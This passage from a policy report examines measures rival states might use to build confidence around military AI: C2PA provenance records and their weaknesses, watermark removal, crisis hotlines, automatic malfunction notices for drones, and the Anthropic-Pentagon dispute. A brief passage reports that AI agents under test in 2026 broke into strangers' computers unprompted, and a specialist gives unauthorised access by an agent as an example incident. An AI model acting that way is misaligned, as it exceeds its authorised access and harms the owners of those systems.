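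No rivals are known to have tried jointly made AI chips, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) or random inspection of the software in each other's weapons. The closest precedents come from nuclear arms control. From 1988 to 2001, under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. The instruments had to keep the warhead's design secret while assuring inspectors that the owner had not rigged them. Engineers demonstrated prototypes meant to do both, but the governments never put them into use.

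## Provenance records for intelligence reports, images and messages

A cryptographic proof can show which model gave an answer, but the people who act on the answer rarely see it in its original form. Analysts and other software may have shortened it, reworded it and mixed it with other material. Provenance records are meant to keep that history attached to the content. They are used for photographs and video, but using them to document AI's part in intelligence reports is still only a proposal.

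### How a chatbot's answer loses its origin

In the Chinese ship case, an analyst turned a chatbot's answer into a standard report that commanders trusted. The table traces a similar answer a little further, and its last two steps are hypothetical.

| Step | What disappears | What the record has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a question | Nothing yet | The model, the question and the documents it used |
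| The analyst copies the answer into a draft | The chat window, the only sign that software wrote it | A link from the claim to the chatbot's answer |
| Software rewrites the draft in the standard format | The original wording | The same link, tied to the claim and not to the words |
| A staff officer shortens the report to one line | The caveats | The weakest source behind the line |
| Another headquarters repeats the line in its own report | The fact that both reports have one origin | The identity of the first report |

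The record is most likely to fail at the second step, because copying text between programs usually drops everything attached to the text.

The last step can make one error appear to come from two sources. An officer who wants a second report before acting would find one, but it would add no evidence, just as a second warning system adds none if it is fed the same faulty data.

### What American sourcing rules cover

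Intelligence Community Directive 206, which took its present form in 2015, already requires American intelligence agencies to cite the sources of finished analysis and describe what affects their credibility. Directive 203 requires analysts to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.

A chatbot's answer fits neither category well. An analyst could cite the ship's manifest and the intercepted signals, both real sources, without saying that software drew the conclusion from them. Both directives predate chatbots, and it is not public whether either applied to the ship report.

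A rule could require analysts to cite an AI model as a source in its own right, giving its name, its version and the question it was asked. This would need no new technology, but it would depend on analysts remembering to do it. Software that recorded these details automatically would be more reliable.

### Signed histories for media files

The main open standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The public knows the records as Content Credentials. Under the technical specification from C2PA (2026), a camera that takes a photograph writes statements, called assertions, such as the camera model, the place and a hash of the image. It gathers these into a claim, signs the claim with a secret key and stores the whole package, called a manifest, inside the file. If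 someone then crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed manifest that refers to the first.

To check the file, a reader's software hashes the image again, compares the result with the signed hash and looks up the signer. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the check can have three results:

- "valid" means that the record and the content are intact, though the signer may be unknown;
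- "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers;
- "no Content Credentials found" means that the file never had a record or has lost it.

A new file's record can also refer to the records of the files used to make it, which is necessary for a report built from several sources. The standard covers PDF and Office documents and, since version 2.3, plain text files. But it protects files, so a sentence that an analyst retypes or pastes elsewhere is no longer protected.

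Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file without the manifest, and re-exporting an image through ordinary software can delete the manifest. Even if the manifest survives, a re-encoded image no longer matches the signed hash.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA recommends two ways to recover a lost record, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, usually carrying a short number that software can use to find the full record. A fingerprint is a value computed from the picture's general appearance. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes little when the picture is altered, so software can search a registry for the closest match.

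Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested watermarks and fingerprints on product photographs that they had compressed, cropped, rotated or otherwise altered. A watermark and the fingerprints together identified 69 per cent of the altered copies. Some alterations were severe, such as cropping each side to 30 per cent of its length, so the figure for ordinary sharing might be higher.

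False matches are a bigger danger in a crisis, because they attach one picture's history to another. The TrustMark watermark was falsely detected in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. Checking that the watermark carries the exact number expected avoids most of these errors. Fingerprint searches produce more false matches as the registry grows. At one false match per ten million comparisons, a search through 100 million images would produce ten on average.

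Deliberate removal is easier than these figures suggest. *WARP* (2026), another benchmark, found that many modern watermarks survive moderate compression, blur and small crops, but that little of them remains after an AI model redraws the image. Any intelligence service could redraw images this way or use a model that never adds a watermark, so watermarks are mostly useful against careless forgers.

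Provenance is even harder to establish for text. All text watermarks are vulnerable to attacks such as paraphrasing, and they work less well on short passages, according to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The analyst in the ship case had a second AI program reword the findings, which could have removed any watermark from the first answer. The second program might have added its own watermark, but that would show only that AI had chosen the words, when commanders needed to know that AI had identified the cargo.

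### What happens on social media

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried a detectable sign of their origin, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-made. When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The signals that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, including Google's SynthID watermark.

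The test used one account on one day. The result was worse in a separate sample of real posts. The researchers judged 43 posts on subjects such as war and elections to be deepfakes, or realistic fabrications that could pass as genuine, and only 14 had a platform label.

European law may improve this. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated media, and a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. But the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not bind a state that forges images of a war.

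### Official guidance and an NSA co-author's doubts

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts jointly endorsed the approach. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) explains the signed records and their watermark and fingerprint backups. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the same text and lists among its themes early and widespread adoption, uses beyond photojournalism, and ways to keep the records intact. The advice covers images, sound and video, but not intelligence reports.

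The US military already uses provenance records in public. C2PA cites DVIDS, the Defense Department's site for official photographs and video, as an example of a site that displays them. A foreign ministry can use such a site to check that a picture came from the Pentagon.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) was harsher. One of its co-authors works at the NSA. It concluded that the standard did not yet meet its own security goals and that nobody should rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Deciding whether to board a foreign ship is surely also a high-stakes use.

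Some of their examples bear on military incidents. They changed the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. In a border dispute, the same change could make a wrecked drone appear to be on the other side of the line. They also replaced the time stamp on a signed image without detection, which would let a forger pass off old footage as new. In another case, a photographer had made a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.

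These are mostly faults in how the standard combines sound cryptographic methods, and engineers could repair them. Version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, think an ordinary camera without an internet connection cannot produce a high-confidence record, because its owner can tamper with it. They recommend secure hardware inside the device. Many military cameras work offline, and a rival would suspect their owners of tampering.

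### Forged media in recent crises

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, a deepfake video appeared to show the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a fabricated front page when he told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the "undisputed king of the skies".

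No public evidence shows that either forgery changed a military decision. Each air force knew how many of its own aircraft had come home, so a fake about its own losses could hardly deceive it. The more plausible danger is political, since a public that believes its side is winning may punish a leader who accepts a ceasefire.

The Iran war fits the same pattern. When fake videos showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, the US command for the region replied that the missiles "didn't even come close", according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. A third country deciding whether to close its ports or evacuate its citizens had less information about the ship than the US Navy did.

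Officials sometimes react to forgeries. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded to a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. His response was a public post, not an order, and the forgery did not require AI. GovConWire also reports that experienced planners at a NATO experiment in late 2025 were susceptible to deepfakes placed in their scenarios. Reality Defender, which supplied the deepfakes, sells software to detect them, and the report includes no figures.

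### What a missing record proves

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". How strongly a missing record suggests forgery depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose an official thinks a video is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and that forgers cannot attach a trusted record. If 10 per cent of genuine videos arrive with a record, a missing record raises the chance of forgery from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If 95 per cent do, it raises the chance to about 95 per cent. But if cameras signed 95 per cent of genuine videos and social media then removed four in five of those records, only 19 per cent of genuine videos would arrive with one, and a missing record would raise the chance to only about 55 per cent.

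For years, then, a missing record will be little help in judging whether a video from the open internet is genuine. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing record as suspicious works only if nearly everything has a record and the parties are not adversaries. A government's internal network comes much closer to meeting these conditions, because one owner chooses the software and can require every report to have a record. Provenance records are therefore better suited to stopping a state from misleading itself than to settling disputes between rivals.

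A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the protected statements since signing, but the scene may still be staged. Attackers can also exploit accurate records. For example, someone could take a genuine photograph of a damaged ship and have an AI tool make a trivial change. The tool would correctly record an AI edit, and viewers might dismiss the whole picture as fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and suggest that checking tools should show which part of an image changed.

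### Keys issued by a rival's companies

A C2PA check treats a signer as trusted if C2PA has approved the signer's certificate authority. Because most of the best-known companies behind the standard are American, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington might press one of them to sign a false record. An American official would have the same doubt about a list of approved authorities kept in Beijing.

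The two states could avoid the problem for official statements. Each ministry could publish its own key, and the other side could keep its own list of keys. A signature would then show that a photograph came from that ministry, which is enough to rule out a forgery by a third party. This would not help with a civilian's phone video of a crash, which is often the most important evidence because neither government made it.

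*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, lists provenance and watermarking among its proposed measures. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues note that a state could commit on its own to marking the AI-generated content it uses in diplomacy and security, but might refuse because states often value being able to deny what they have done. No government is known to have made such a commitment to a rival.

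### Labels and human checking

An episode before the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports Tian Feng's argument, made after the ship case, for checking information against several sources. The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts read them carefully, compared them with genuine correspondence and concluded, without needing a provenance label, that they were forgeries.

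But careful reading takes time, and a label can help staff choose which reports to check. In the earlier example, an office issues 300 reports a day, six of which contain serious errors, and staff who check 80 at random let an average of 4.4 errors through. Suppose a record shows that AI supplied a key fact in 60 of the reports, and that those 60 contain four of the six errors. If staff read all 60 and 20 of the others at random, an average of about 1.8 errors get through. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on errors being more common in reports where AI supplied key facts.

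The label therefore needs to distinguish reports in which AI supplied a fact from those in which it only tidied the layout. If both got the same label, nearly every report would soon have one, and staff would again be checking at random. Labels may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content increased belief in misleading content without a label. In an intelligence office, an unlabelled report might contain a chatbot's answer that an analyst had pasted in by hand.

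## Hotlines and automatic incident notices

An official who doubts a report about a rival's forces can check its sources or ask the rival. Asking helps only if the message gets through quickly, is clearly genuine, and reaches someone who knows the facts and is allowed to discuss them. Governments have run crisis hotlines since 1963. Automatic incident notices, in which software would report a malfunction without being asked, are still only an idea for military AI.

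### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Two days later, Khrushchev had a reply read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened on 30 August.

The main cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was necessary because the cable could fail, as it did when a Finnish farmer cut it with a plough. Operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a leader needed the line.

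To keep messages secret, the sender's machine combined each character with a random character from a tape that operators used only once, and the receiving machine reversed this with an identical tape. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy, so neither had to reveal a cipher it used elsewhere. A message that decoded into readable text almost certainly came from someone who held the tape. But an attacker on the cable who guessed a word and its position could replace it with another of the same length without the tape. A digital signature would expose that change.

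On the Washington-Moscow hotline, each government wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. On 10 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that Moscow might take necessary actions, "including military", if Israel did not stop. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text and confirmed that it included the word "military". A live conversation through interpreters would have left no time for that check.

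The most useful hotline message of the 1967 Six-Day War was a routine notice about aircraft movements. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have seen the aircraft heading towards the fighting and concluded that the United States was joining the war. Washington used the line again in the 1973 Middle East war (War on the Rocks, 2026).

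### Notices between duty officers

Leaders can't handle every unexpected event themselves. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers staff them day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area in a fixed format that leaves little to translate.

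A correct notice can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket that scientists launched from its territory in January 1995, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they established that the rocket was no threat. A channel therefore needs a route from the office that receives notices to the officers monitoring for attacks, and someone at each end with the authority to act.

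In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. These resemble AI malfunctions more than missile launches do, because the victim often cannot tell who caused them or whether they were deliberate. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks says he used the hotline, but press reports at the time said he used the new cyber channel. The warning concerned a deliberate operation, so it is poor evidence of how well such a channel clears up mistakes.

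### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together, which differ in a few words.

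| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the White House wording does not limit the US-China AI safety channel to very advanced systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

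The omissions in both announcements matter more than the difference in names. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, points out that the governments gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A naval drone that malfunctioned could fall under that memorandum, the AI channel or both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations for the AI channel, has no command over the navy. Unless the two governments decide in advance which applies, officers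 could lose the first hour of an incident working out which office to contact.

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If that conversation counts as the promised exchange, it met both versions of the deadline.

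News coverage up to 20 November does not describe a separate session between officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had not yet published its account of the summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is an aggregator and Global Times' account of Xi's remarks does not mention an agreement. Neither government is known to have announced that the incident channel is working.

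### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published proposals for managing AI incidents, mainly concerned with cyber operations. As The Straits Times reports, Jiang described how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He proposed a dedicated military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

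Of these three messages, an honest government could usually send only "still under investigation" within minutes. It may take days to establish that an operation was accidental. A government that immediately calls an operation accidental and then has to correct itself will find it harder to convince others the next time.

Sisson also proposed that only humans be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, and Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. These limits would make a notice easier to interpret. If both countries had forbidden such attacks, a government that detected one would have more reason to suspect a malfunction or a third party, provided it believed the other country's promise. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

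Specialists have since suggested what should trigger a notice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about incidents involving nuclear command.

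Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A lost drone is simpler to report because the armed forces that own it already know something has gone wrong.

### A notice for a machine out of control

No two rival states are known to have agreed to notify each other when an autonomous system malfunctions, but a 1971 nuclear agreement offers a model. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

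A notice for an uncrewed boat could work in a similar way. The entries in this table are invented.

| Field | Example | Could software fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Unarmed patrol boat, 12 metres long | Yes, from the fleet register |
| Position | 4 nautical miles south of the agreed line, heading north at 12 knots | Only the last confirmed position |
| Time control was lost | 03:14 UTC | Yes, from the control station's records |
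| Expected behaviour | Stops its engines after 10 minutes without contact | Yes, from the settings loaded before the mission |
| Cause | Under investigation | No |
| Permission to disable | Yes, if it crosses the line | Only if an officer approved this in advance |

Once a control station loses contact with a boat, the boat's last confirmed position soon goes out of date. At 12 knots, the boat could be up to 2 nautical miles from that position after 10 minutes and 12 after an hour. The notice should give the time of the last confirmed position and the greatest distance the boat could have covered since. A public broadcast from the boat would be more accurate, if its transmitter still worked.

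The neighbour can use radar to check whether the boat behaves as expected. If the boat follows its settings, it will stop at 03:24, about 2 miles short of the line. If it is still moving at 03:25, either the fault has also affected the software that should have stopped it or the notice was false. In both cases, the neighbour should treat the boat as unpredictable.

Permission to disable the boat would do the most to prevent a clash. A captain who fires on another navy's boat normally risks an armed response, but with permission can stop a dangerous boat without starting a fight. A deceiver that granted permission would also have to give up the boat and any right to complain. Software shouldn't decide whether to grant permission, but a commander could approve it before launch for cheap, unarmed boats. A notice about an armed boat would need further fields, such as the weapons aboard and the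 safe distance for other vessels.

### Speed and credibility

In this example, the boat would reach the line 20 minutes after losing contact if its engines kept running. Software could send the notice within a minute, which would leave the neighbour 19 minutes to warn its patrols. If officers and diplomats took 40 minutes to draft and approve the same message, the boat would be 4 miles beyond the line. An aircraft flying at 100 knots from the same position would cross the line in under two and a half minutes, so even an automatic notice would leave little time for a warning.

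Software could also send far too many notices. Suppose a navy has 500 uncrewed craft and each loses contact three times a day. If every loss triggered a notice, the software would send 1,500 a day, and the duty officers receiving them would soon stop reading them. If 1 loss in 50 lasts more than two minutes, and 1 in 10 of those happens near a border, limiting notices to these cases would reduce them to about three a day.

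An automatic notice is less credible than one from a person because nobody's reputation depends on it. An officer who signs a false statement risks their career, and a minister who repeats it risks embarrassment. A state could program its system to send false notices and later blame them on another software fault. The key for signing automatic messages must also be stored on a networked machine, where it is easier to steal than a key kept in a safe.

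A notice is somewhat more credible if it is sent before the boat reaches the line, because an intruder would lose surprise by sending it. It also becomes more credible if the boat then stops as predicted. Suppose the neighbour thinks a notice is equally likely to be honest or false. If boats stop as predicted after 90 per cent of honest notices and 20 per cent of false ones, a boat that stops on time raises the probability that the notice was honest from 50 to about 82 per cent.

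Hotlines and automatic notices work best together. Software could send the facts at once, and a named officer could confirm or correct them within an hour. The receiving state should not let its own software lower an alert when a notice arrives, because an attacker could then lower the alert by sending a false notice.

### CATALINK

Hotlines can fail because of physical destruction, cyberattacks or electronic warfare, and AI-generated audio and video can now imitate a leader, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. The institute, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a crisis link that would keep working in these conditions. The proposal grew out of meetings the institute held at Stanford University in 2019. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes its design principle as "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible.

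The Institute for Security and Technology describes a hotline system with three parts. The Puck is a simple device with an open-source design that would send leaders' text messages within minutes. The Broker would choose a path for each message. The third part is a mesh network, in which many relay points pass messages to one another over several radio frequencies and other channels, so that a message can take another route if one fails. If an attack had a 70 per cent chance of cutting each of four routes, and the routes failed independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 76 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single route. Routes that share a satellite or a power station would give less protection.

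Open-source designs suit rivals because each state can inspect the plans and build its own device without trusting the other side's chips or programs. Text is harder to misuse than voice because imitating a president's voice doesn't help a forger who lacks the right key. But a text message does not prove that the leader, rather than an aide, wrote it.

No government is known to have adopted CATALINK, although the European Leadership Network, a group of European security experts, says the project is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) still presented it as a potential solution. The institute intends it to supplement existing hotlines. An ordinary secure line would be enough for most AI incidents, but CATALINK would matter if an incident had already led to fighting that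 damaged ordinary communications.

### Calls that nobody answers

A working hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Lower-ranking officers have little freedom to act on their own. Chinese strategists have also objected that crisis mechanisms make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

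This is a serious weakness in any plan that needs a conversation, but it matters less for a notice about one's own equipment. If an American boat drifts towards the Chinese coast, Washington needs Beijing only to read the message and pass it to the right patrol ship, not to negotiate. The two governments could also agree to acknowledge each notice automatically, so that the sender knows it has arrived. But if a Chinese drone drifts towards Guam and Beijing sends no notice, the United States still has no information.

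Routine use of these channels might make officials more willing to answer. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, calls in its title for a "habit of talking". The hourly tests on the 1963 line are one example. Monthly practice notices between the American and Chinese navies would at least give junior officers standing permission to handle the messages. They probably would not change how Beijing handles a confrontation that its leaders regard as political, as they did the balloon incident.

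### Lies and admissions of weakness

States have lied to rivals through back channels. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who passed private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedy brothers, assured the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, when nuclear missiles were already on their way. Kennedy's government still agreed to the hotline eight months later because it had needed to negotiate with the Soviets despite the deception.

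A false malfunction notice could hide the start of an attack. One clue that a notice is false is the number of craft it lists. If each of ten drones independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control on a given day, the chance that exactly five will do so that day is about one in four trillion. A faulty update or heavy jamming could still disable five at once, so a notice about several craft would need to name a common cause that the neighbouring state could check. Without one, that state should put its forces on alert.

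Honest notices carry a different risk, because a rival can learn from them that a valuable machine is adrift and roughly where to find it. Engineers can learn a great deal from an intact aircraft, such as the American stealth drone that Iran captured in December 2011 and put on display. A rival can also learn that its jamming works. If Chinese forces tested a new jammer at 03:14 and an American notice gave the same time for a loss of control, China could infer that the jammer had worked.

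Owners can reduce this risk by sending notices only when a craft is likely to enter the other state's territory or endanger its ships. By then the other state will probably see the craft on radar anyway. Owners could also round the time in the notice to the nearest quarter of an hour, although a less exact notice is harder to check. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Owners of the most secret aircraft will probably accept the risk of a misunderstanding and send nothing.

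### What the Vienna Document survived

Europe has the longest record of military information exchange among many states. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 led to the Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It covers Central Asia and Europe, including Russia as far east as the Urals, but not the territory of the United States and Canada, which also take part. Each year the states exchange data on their forces. They announce exercises involving at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and admit a limited number of inspectors. The document also calls for them to report and explain hazardous military incidents, to prevent misunderstandings. A notice about a lost drone would fall under this provision.

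The exchanges continued for years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when Ukraine used the rules to invite foreign inspectors. But Russia exploited a gap that lets a state skip the 42 days' notice if it orders an exercise without warning its own troops. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces massing near its border. The document gives a state 48 hours to answer such a request. Russia did not answer, and it invaded on 24 February.

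War on the Rocks argues that departures from agreed behaviour can provide early warning. Russia's silence was such a warning, but it was not decisive, because satellites had already shown the troops and the American government was publicly predicting an invasion. In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the document.

When Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would still send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Unlike data on troops and bases, which help an enemy in a war, a launch notice helps the state that sends it by lowering the risk that the other side will mistake a test for an attack and shoot back.

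Notices about drones that have lost control resemble launch notices in this way, so they could outlast a broader exchange about what each side's AI can do. They would probably stop if the two states went to war with each other, because each would then be trying to sink the other's boats whether or not anyone was controlling them.

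## What companies build and what they control

An automatic incident notice would need software in a control station, a recorder on the boat and a chip to protect the signing key. Armed forces buy most of this equipment from private companies, so companies would build many of the measures states might use to reassure one another, but they control much less of the information that a rival state wants.

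### Who holds what

| Type of organisation | What it holds | What it already supplies | What only a government can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), test results and, for ordinary customers, usage logs | Published test reports, known as system cards | Records of how its armed forces used a model |
| Weapons and drone makers | Radios, recorders and control software | Settings for what a drone does when it loses its link | The settings and orders for a particular mission |
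| Chip makers | The keys that vouch for genuine chips | Attestation reports from data-centre chips | Permission for a foreign inspector to check a weapon |
| Satellite and mapping firms | Images that the observed state does not control | Pictures of bases, ships and aircraft | The reason the forces are there |
| Standards bodies | Common formats | The Content Credentials standard for signed media | An order that its armed forces use the format |

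In 2021 a United Nations report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, and specialists disagreed about whether the description was accurate. Shoker and colleagues use the case to argue that military AI needs documents that help outsiders interpret a system's behaviour after an accident. The manufacturer could have published what the drone could do, but only the force that launched it knew which mode it was in. A chip maker may know even less than the drone's manufacturer. Nvidia, for example, had no obvious way to learn that one of its small computers had ended up in a Russian attack drone.

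### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for large AI models. The proceedings list 23 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the University of California and several think tanks, including CNAS and CSET. Other participants chose to stay anonymous. No named author listed a Chinese institution or a weapons maker as their employer, so the proposed measures are largely a Western guess at what rivals might accept.

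| Measure proposed in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | China and the United States have agreed on an AI incident channel, but neither has announced that it is working |
| Incident sharing | Companies publish some reports voluntarily; the international security database that participants suggested does not appear to exist |
| System cards | Routine for leading commercial models, rare for military systems |
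| Provenance records and watermarks | In some cameras and software, and on the Pentagon's public media site |
| Joint red-teaming | Done by allies, not by rivals |
| Tabletop exercises | Think tanks run them, seldom with officials from both sides |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Researchers publish crisis benchmarks, but rival states have not exchanged results |

The workshop did not cause all of this, since OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 five months before the proceedings appeared. But the measures that a company can carry out alone have spread much further than those that need two rival governments to cooperate.

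The participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would join an incident-sharing scheme, or how others could know that the reports were accurate. They suggested treating dangerous new abilities in a model and large-scale misuse by people as separate categories. Neither category quite fits what happened in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into strangers' computers without anyone telling them to.

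### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep limits on how the American military could use its AI, and the dispute went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

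Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In his January acceleration strategy, he had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

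On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal supply chain risk designations under two separate laws. The next day a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

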